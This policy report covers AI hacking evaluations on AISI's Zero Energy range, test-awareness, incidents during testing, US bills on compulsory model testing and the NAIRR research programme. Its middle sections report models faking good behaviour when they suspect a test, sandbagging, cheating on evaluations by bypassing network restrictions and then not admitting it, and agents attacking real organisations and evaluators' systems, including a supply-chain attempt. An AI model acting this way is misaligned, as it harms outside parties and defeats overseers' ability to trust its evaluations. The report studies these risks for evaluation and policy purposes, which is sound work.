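AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

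| Range | Model | Month of report (2026) | Full successes | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | under 1% to 45% |
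| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Both Astra models always succeeded, so they differed only in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These prices would deter hardly any criminals.

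The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, forming hypotheses about how the defences behaved, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. Zero Energy required original security research, which makes the result more important than another success on a network with a planted route, where a model can succeed by recognising familiar kinds of flaws.

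### What twelve successes can establish

The ranges in the table's last column are wide because there were few attempts. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so 12 out of 12 does not rule out a failure rate of one in four. To raise the lower limit from 74% to 95% by the same standard, AISI would need 72 successes in a row. At the median price that would cost about $12,000, very little relative to AISI's budget. AISI has released a tool that directs attempts to where the uncertainty is greatest and stops once an estimate is precise enough.

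Smaller differences between models are even less certain. Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance. If two equally good versions had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the successes would be split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

The evidence for the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is much stronger. Sol had no successes, and even if it made only 12 attempts, that result would be hard to reconcile with a success rate above about 26%, far below the 72% at the bottom of GPT-6 Astra's range. The exact rate hardly matters to an attacker, because someone whose model succeeds 74% of the time has a 93% chance of getting in at least once in two attempts, unless the first alerts the defenders.

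The larger uncertainty is that all 23 successes took place on the same network, and more runs there would not remove it. The models can repeat their success on that network, but the results don't show how many other companies' networks they could break into. Success on one network is compatible with a model that could break into only 2.5% of similar ones. Testing 12 different networks once each would be far more informative than testing one network 12 times, but each network takes months to build.

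### The limits that AISI reported

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Such safeguards offer only moderate reassurance, because AISI's red team got round those on an OpenAI chatbot in about six hours in the spring. An attacker who did the same could still lose the account, because companies also monitor how people use their models.

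An error in the network's configuration made the test easier than AISI intended. Models could reach internal systems from the start, although without passwords, so they did not have to get in from outside. If a model could get in only half the time, its overall success rate would fall from nearly 100% to about 50%. AISI has not measured this, but it plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

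The defences were also incomplete. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well on its virtual machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice it, though a team that only works office hours might miss it.

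Other features make it hard to tell whether Zero Energy is easier or harder to attack than a real company. It has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, no real users who make mistakes, and none of the old, half-forgotten machines that attackers often exploit. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, but did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

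The private testing company Irregular reached a more reassuring result for GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because Zero Energy was hardened but lacked some protections and gave the models a head start. Under OpenAI's rating scale, a model can reach the "Critical" level by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to that description, so a model's rating could depend heavily on how well defended a target must be to count as hardened.

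AISI also expects its results to understate the models' abilities in some respects, because better software around the models, a larger budget or a person steering them could all improve their performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker.

Live defenders would make the ranges more realistic. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI agents that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond to intrusions during the attack. It mainly argues that fixed ranges become easier for the best agents, whereas AI defenders improve along with the attackers. Zero Energy's short life supports the first claim. However, the score would then depend on both the attacking and defending models. If a new attacker did better, testers would also have to run it against the old defender to find out whether the attacker had improved or the defender was weak.

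Based on the results, NCSC has warned companies to treat any analysis of their hacking risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Haigh also expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. The forecast relies on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISSI estimated a longer gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its figure averaged five fields, including hacking.

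### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to break a rule.

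Models can find clues in the test environment itself. In April AISI described putting an open-source agent into a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its computer system. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines some types of test more than others. A success on a cyber range is hard to fake, so the Astra models' results remain valid even if the models knew that the network was artificial. A failure is less reliable evidence, because the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as a possibility. A model might do it to improve its chances of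 release or to receive less monitoring. In an alignment evaluation, good behaviour is the less reliable evidence, because a suspicious model could be faking it.

The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose a model never breaks rules when it suspects a test and breaks them in 10% of tasks when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 5% of real tasks, testers would see a violation rate of 0.4%, while users would see 9.5%, about 24 times as high. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, the two rates would be the same and the evaluation would be accurate.

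Testers usually detect a model's suspicion by reading the reasoning it writes while it works, so they miss any suspicion it does not write down. AISI found similar gaps when it studied cheating. It ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat, for instance by looking up answers online or getting round network restrictions. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted to the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

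### Tests that reached real systems

A model that cheats on a test can also act outside the test environment. AISI once set up a hacking evaluation incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI reported no damage.

A more serious incident followed between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI was testing agents on two hacking challenges with some safeguards off and access to the open internet. Staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, ended the tests and investigated. Agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts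 failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm (Willison, 2026). In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning tampering with software that other people will install.

The internet access was deliberate. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI thought it might have contributed, along with the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. Adding such instructions would be easy, but AISI's cheating study suggests that they would not be enough on their own, since its definition of cheating included breaking a stated rule.

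Several companies had similar incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Suspicion of being tested can lead a model to sandbag, but Anthropic's cases involved the opposite danger, that a model too ready to believe it is in a test may attack a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise.

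The American guidance of October 2026, which the NSA and CAISSI helped write, gives organisations that test agents general advice on preventing such incidents. Britain's autumn budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. In October, AISI described changes to its own security. It ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off.

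Cutting the connection protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. A real attacker's agent can look up documentation, download tools and use outside services, none of which was possible in Zero Energy. Testers who want to know the most a model can do have a reason to restore the connection, but they would then need to be confident they could stop the agent before it reached anyone else.

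## Proposals in Congress for a permanent test programme

In Britain and the United States, the government can test an unreleased model only if its maker agrees. The executive order of June 2026 rules out a compulsory licence, so compulsory tests would probably need an act of Congress. Members of Congress have proposed several permanent test programmes since 2024. The proposals differ on which department would run the tests and whether companies could refuse them. None had become law by early December 2026.

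### A research testbed at the NSA

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have given the NSA's existing AI security centre a basis in law and the new job of running a subsidised testbed for researchers from universities and private companies. With an AI company's consent, the centre could have let those researchers study the company's proprietary model in a secure environment.

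The bill would have let the NSA restrict what the researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the companies' own secrets. The agency's director could also have used incentives in contracts to encourage companies to submit models, which might have given a firm hoping to sell software to the agency a reason to agree.

The bill did not set aside any money. Senator Warner's office (2024) published a statement from IBM that supported the bill and urged Congress to fund its measures adequately. The NSA was supposed to rely as far as possible on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

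The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Secure A.I. Act* (2024). The NSA's centre continued without it and gives the kind of advice on secure AI that the bill also called for. Trump's order of June 2026 gave the NSA's director a classified benchmark but created no testbed for outside researchers.

### Compulsory tests at the Department of Energy

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would perform that many in about 12 days. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data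 and model weights.

The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and jailbreaking methods at least as strong as those they expected in the real world. Independent assessors would also run classified tests where feasible. Each company would receive a formal report on the risks in its model. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The bill does not require a public report. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

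The bill would ban release by any company that had not taken part in the test programme or had withheld material, but it sets no pass mark. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test, and Congress would then have the evidence to decide whether to write stricter rules. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstates the bill by reporting that it would keep a model off the market until it met the required safety criteria.

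The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. A year of minimum fines comes to $365 million, which would ruin a small developer but cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue only 0.7% of that revenue.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. It also argues that a duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, is regulation in practice and would certainly grow into active regulation. The sponsors could reply that this is partly the purpose, since the bill calls for the department to recommend licensing requirements. The bill also has no clause on protecting the material, which is harder to defend. The department would hold several companies' weights, code and training data, the kind of material that the CSIS study of laboratory partnerships warned thieves would want.

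The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

### The Commerce Department's centre and licensed auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June, two days after Trump's order. The draft would write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law under its name at the time, CAISI. The centre would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, support red-teaming, and work on testbeds with allied countries. It would still depend on public information and whatever companies chose to provide.

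The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre receives now, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A separate testbed programme, run by the Department of Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation, would bring public and private laboratories together to evaluate AI systems.

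The compulsory part of the draft is an audit of the largest developers twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Federally licensed private organisations would do the audits. The draft defines an audit as a check of whether the developer follows the act and whether its plans, monitoring and precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate. The definition does not mention attacking the model. A careful auditor would presumably ask for the company's own test results, but could approve a sound plan for hacking tests without running any. The Commerce centre would then analyse the auditors' reports.

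The sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved the bill on the Commerce centre (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared the committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

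The vote on that bill was unanimous, but the centre's funding fell to $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre would need. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he still expects the figure to end up near $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that the centre needed resources to recruit experts, who could easily earn more at private companies.

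The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

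Much of the opposition to the June draft had little to do with testing. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, objected, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models, as Lau and colleagues report.

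### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a stronger role for the government's own testers. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

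A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the coalition accepts that voluntary commitments are a step forward but argues that they cover only what the companies allow.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and close. A catastrophe would mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts'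 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that companies could pay these evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient with the client, unless someone else chooses the evaluator.

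### A company that refuses a test

Suppose a large developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A former employee tells a reporter that the model broke into several test networks without help. The government asks to examine the model before release, and the company refuses.

| Proposal | Could the government insist on a test? | What could follow a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (2024) | No, the company must consent | Perhaps the loss of contract incentives |
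| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Yes, and it could demand the weights | A fine of at least $1 million a day and a ban on release |
| Great American AI Act draft, Commerce centre (June 2026) | No | Nothing, but the centre could test the model after release |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Private auditors would assess the company's practices | Penalties, and suspension if the risk were imminent |
| Senate negotiators' plan (September 2026) | Yes, by sending government auditors | Undecided, possibly a court case |
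| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Registered evaluators would review the model | A judge could halt the model if the risk were imminent |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill deals most directly with companies that refuse to take part. The duty begins when a company takes steps towards a training run, so fines could start long before release and would continue if the company kept the model for its own use. But the bill gives the department no power to seize the weights, so a rich company could pay the minimum fine and keep its model secret for months.

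Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only by showing that it was an imminent danger. If the company refused to let anyone examine the model, the government would have little evidence beyond the employee's account. Much would depend on whether the auditors could run their own hacking tests. A model that broke into a test network might also not qualify as an imminent risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage, even if the test predicted real attacks well.

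Another difficulty is that the June draft counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The employee's account fits that description, but a model that is dangerous mainly when a skilled criminal directs it at each step would not.

A voluntary scheme still has some use, because a company's refusal to submit a model can be evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerously good at hacking, and companies submit half of those and 90% of the harmless ones. They hold back ten dangerous models and eight harmless ones, so a withheld model has a 56% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% for models in general. The scheme misses half of the dangerous models, but officials know which models to investigate, though they still need some power to do so. Outsiders cannot draw the same inference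 when the government keeps the list of participants secret, as it does under the White House framework.

Hawley has also backed making companies liable for harm instead of requiring tests. In October, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. In the imagined case, the government still could not examine the model, but the employee's account would make it hard for the company to claim ignorance after an attack. Basing liability on what a company knew could discourage it from testing, though the words "reason to know" reduce that incentive.

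### Which department should run it

The case for the Department of Energy rests on its 17 laboratories. They employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in another bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, as published by AGORA. The department has classified computers large enough to run a frontier model, and its weapons scientists can judge a model's answers on nuclear matters that no other testers may lawfully discuss. It has less of an advantage in testing hacking ability. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have it estimate the chance that a model damages civil liberties or the labour market, which physicists are no better placed to judge than anyone else. The department is also a customer of an AI developer, since its Livermore laboratory has extended Claude to all its staff.

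The NSA could write the most realistic hacking test, but it works in secret and wants to use the models it would be judging. Warner and Tillis's testbed would have reduced the secrecy by letting outside researchers publish their findings. But companies might have hesitated to share an unreleased model with an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign computers.

The Commerce Department has agreements with five leading developers and has published more of its methods than the others. It is vulnerable to political pressure, as the instruction to stop publishing assessments showed. Putting the centre into law would protect its existence and perhaps its budget, but the June draft lets the commerce secretary choose the director, so such a law would not have kept Collin Burns in the post.

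Congress could divide the work among several agencies. Companies would have to submit models to the Commerce centre, which would pass nuclear questions to the Department of Energy and hacking questions to the NSA. The TRAINS Taskforce already brings these agencies together to test models that companies volunteer. Dividing the work looks better than any of the single-host designs, because the centre could publish the results that are not secret while the specialists kept their own material. It would work only if Congress also gave the centre a duty to publish and the money to handle every model submitted.

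### How much compulsory tests would slow release

Opponents of new rules mostly argue that they would slow AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump has argued that strongly implemented regulation would bankrupt the industry. A compulsory test would cause some delay, the length of which would depend on the number of testers.

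If a red team needs a month for each model, it can test 12 a year. If companies submit ten a year at irregular times, the team is busy for a fraction ρ = 10/12 of the year. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) test lengths, or two and a half months, which makes the average delay three and a half months including the test. A second team would cut the average wait to about three days. A compulsory programme with no new money, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, is therefore the version most likely to cause the delays that opponents fear.

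Delaying a release by three and a half months would use up nearly all of the lead in hacking ability that the best closed models have over open-weight ones, by the lower estimate of Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies could still develop their next models during the delay, so American research would lose less time than American customers.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, and it does not specify whether a company has "participated" once it hands over the material or only when the testers are done. A clause that let a company release its model if the department missed a 30-day deadline would settle the question and give the department a reason to test the most worrying models first.

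Mandatory testing could even help the more cautious companies. When testing is voluntary, a developer that submits a model and waits for the result can lose customers to a rival that does not. A rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies subject to American law.

The bills now before Congress lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. In September Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

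## The National AI Research Resource

Many of the people who study how AI systems fail work at universities, and few universities have the computers to train a large model or even run one. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students computing time, data, models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, leads it.

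### The task force's plan

By 2020 academics such as Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, were urging the government to create a national research cloud, a set of computers that researchers across the country could share. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the idea for NAIRR began with a letter to the research community about this need. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force on the idea. Its 12 experts, including Li and a scientist from Lawrence Livermore, came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations.

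In its January 2023 plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) proposed that several federal agencies pay universities, laboratories and companies to provide computers, data, testbeds and software, which researchers would reach through one website. It advised against having one organisation run all the computers. One agency would host the programme, a committee of agencies would set its direction, and an independent operator would run it day to day.

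According to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), each agency would have a share of computing time to give researchers, and the operator would award the rest after peer review of their requests.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for three rounds of computers, data and software at $750 million each. There would be a new round every two years, so researchers would always have some equipment less than about two years old, and each round would last six years. The operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators another $5 million. The task force also suggested starting a pilot at once, so researchers would not have to wait for Congress.

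### A pilot built on contributions

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required the pilot, and NSF launched it in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued. NSF did not receive the money in the task force's plan, so it relied on its existing budget and contributions from other agencies and companies. "No funding has yet been appropriated for NAIRR," NSF told applicants in its 2024 *NAIRR Pilot IIS Office Hours*.

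NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofit organisations as partners. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and on the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, where researchers try out specialised AI chips. DARPA offered open-source tools, including some for making AI systems robust to attack, and NIST offered advice on testing and managing risk. Other agencies shared data, such as the Census of Agriculture.

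Nvidia promised $30 million, of which $24 million was computing time, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to Claude. The contributions with a stated dollar value total at most about $57 million, less than a tenth of what the task force wanted the government to spend every two years. This total leaves out the federal computers and large gifts with no stated value, such as a million hours of GPU time.

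Partners can also withdraw what they have offered. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Its list of machines did not include Summit, which the Department of Energy had kept running for an extra year for this kind of work, according to the department's *DOE is Enabling Artificial Intelligence Research Infrastructure, Development, and Use*.

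The pilot lost most of its computing power when it lost Summit. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in May 2024 that the pilot's computers matched about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard chip for training large models. Summit supplied 87.5% of that, so the rest came to about 625 H100s. By January 2026 the university centres had added newer machines, and the list that Dahan and colleagues presented included about 1,360 chips of the H100 generation. That is well under half of the original total, and other users share those machines. By comparison, Meta had said that it would buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

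### How a researcher gets computing time

Applicants must work through an eligible US organisation, usually a university or nonprofit. With a few exceptions, they need not be US citizens. The project must involve AI, and the researchers must publish their results openly. They have 12 months to use the resources they receive. Projects under the first call, in 2024, were expected to finish within six months.

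The National AI Research Resource now accepts four kinds of request. Most researchers make an ordinary research request of no more than three pages. Teachers can ask for resources for a course. Newcomers can make a start-up request for up to three months on one machine, and reviewers answer within two weeks. Since August 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for a "deep partnership", in which they work closely with staff from a company or other provider.

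Reviewers consider research requests about once a month. At least two of them read each proposal and judge whether the method is feasible and whether the team is ready to begin and needs as much computing as it asks for. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines and may reduce the amount of computing they receive. Applicants should hear the decision within three months, and setting up their access takes another one to three weeks.

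Every organisation that provides resources, including the AI companies, has a representative on the matching committee. This could be awkward for a researcher who plans to look for weaknesses in one of those companies' models. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the private partners, but those who need the companies' own services cannot. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, said in Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* that government-funded programmes also need safeguards to keep researchers independent of the government.

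Dahan and colleagues advise applicants to show how they calculated the computing time they need. In their example, the 150 students in a course each need an online notebook for six hours a week over 18 weeks, or 16,200 hours in total. For a final project, each student also needs a powerful GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, which adds 3,000 GPU-hours.

Research requests work the same way. Suppose a team wants to know how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor in a small language model. In a start-up project, the team finds that one training run takes eight GPU-hours. It plans to test five models with four amounts of poisoned data and repeat each combination ten times. That makes 200 runs and 1,600 GPU-hours, which a reviewer can quickly check.

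NAIRR can support many projects of this size. After NSF paid for extra chips, two University of Illinois machines, Delta and DeltaAI, began supplying NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on Nvidia's older A100 chip, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That equals about 300 A100s running day and night. If the team's estimate were in A100 hours, these machines could support about 1,600 such projects a year.

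CSET found that all the pilot's computers, running together without pause, could in theory have trained GPT-4 in about 64 days. But CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* also found that the pilot had set aside about 3.3 million hours for AI projects, which would probably be enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not enough to train GPT-4. NAIRR is therefore much better suited to studying and attacking existing open-weight models than to building competing ones.

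### The secure track

NSF leads three of NAIRR's four tracks, which cover open research, data and models, and teaching. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead the fourth, NAIRR Secure, for research on legally protected data such as medical records. Its rules are meant to protect the privacy of patients and other people in the data, not state secrets.

The task force proposed that the secure part of NAIRR consist of one or more enclaves, sealed computer systems that all follow the same security rules. It recommended a checklist called the Five Safes. For a study of hospital records, the managers of an enclave would ask whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers are trained and trustworthy, whether the computer stops anyone from copying the records, whether the hospital has removed names and other identifying details, and whether the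 results could still reveal something about a patient. The last check matters for AI because a trained model is a result too and may have memorised some of the records.

Oak Ridge had a head start because it already held large medical databases. With the Department of Veterans Affairs, it had built CITADEL, a system for moving and analysing veterans' health records on Summit without exposing them. The Department of Energy offered CITADEL to NAIRR researchers who used Summit. The OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that ran Summit, reported that the next joint projects would use two decades of records to study diseases from cancer to mental illness. Oak Ridge also describes an enclave for health data that has physical and software barriers and follows federal medical privacy rules. Researchers can bring their own tools into it.

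An enclave protects records by requiring researchers to work inside it, which is slow and limits how many people can use the data. Another approach is to create artificial records that resemble the real ones. According to OpenMined's *One Year In*, the Department of Energy started a project that uses generative AI to write synthetic pathology reports, and Oak Ridge researchers used NAIRR Secure resources to develop models that produce cancer reports. Hospitals could share such reports far more freely than real ones. However, a model trained on real patients' records may reproduce one of them almost exactly, especially if the patient has a rare cancer. Before the reports are shared, somebody should test the model by attacking it, for example by trying to find out whether a particular patient was in its training data. Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024)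 describes another project with Oak Ridge on protecting patient data, which won computing time in the pilot's first round.

Researchers can also leave the records where they are and send their program to each institution that holds them. Each hospital or university runs the program on its own computers and returns only a summary or an updated model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this purpose, is a NAIRR partner. According to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, it finished a project with Concordia University Wisconsin on machine learning for student retention, using federally protected records held by more than one institution. Another partner, Datavant, contributed $2.6 million in software and staff time, including a tool that links a patient's records across databases while protecting the patient's privacy.

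The secure track is still small and experimental. NSF describes its work as "exploring" such systems, and its published totals do not show how many projects have used them. The list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 had one specialised secure environment, an enclave for statistical analysis of federal data. Demand seems to exceed supply. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025), Katie Antypas, who directs the NSF office that oversees NAIRR, counted demand for secure resources among the main lessons of the pilot's first year.

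### The record so far

The pilot approved 35 projects in its first round in the spring of 2024. By April 2025, according to Antypas, it had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way. In early 2026 NSF counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, and by September it counted more than 800 projects.

There were therefore about 58% as many projects as requests in April 2025. This is only a rough measure of unmet demand, since some requests were probably still under review, reviewers may have rejected others because the plans were weak, and scientists who expected to fail may never have applied. Researchers were using 80% of the partners' contributions at the time, even though many applicants had no award. This may be partly because companies give what they have to spare, which isn't always what researchers need. Antypas also noted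 that the largest projects might have to pool resources from several providers.

NSF's totals count the people NAIRR reached but don't measure the quality of the research. NAIRR's partners often give medical examples. NVIDIA describes a Boston University system that drafts reports on disease outbreaks in about two minutes, a job that used to take experts several hours.

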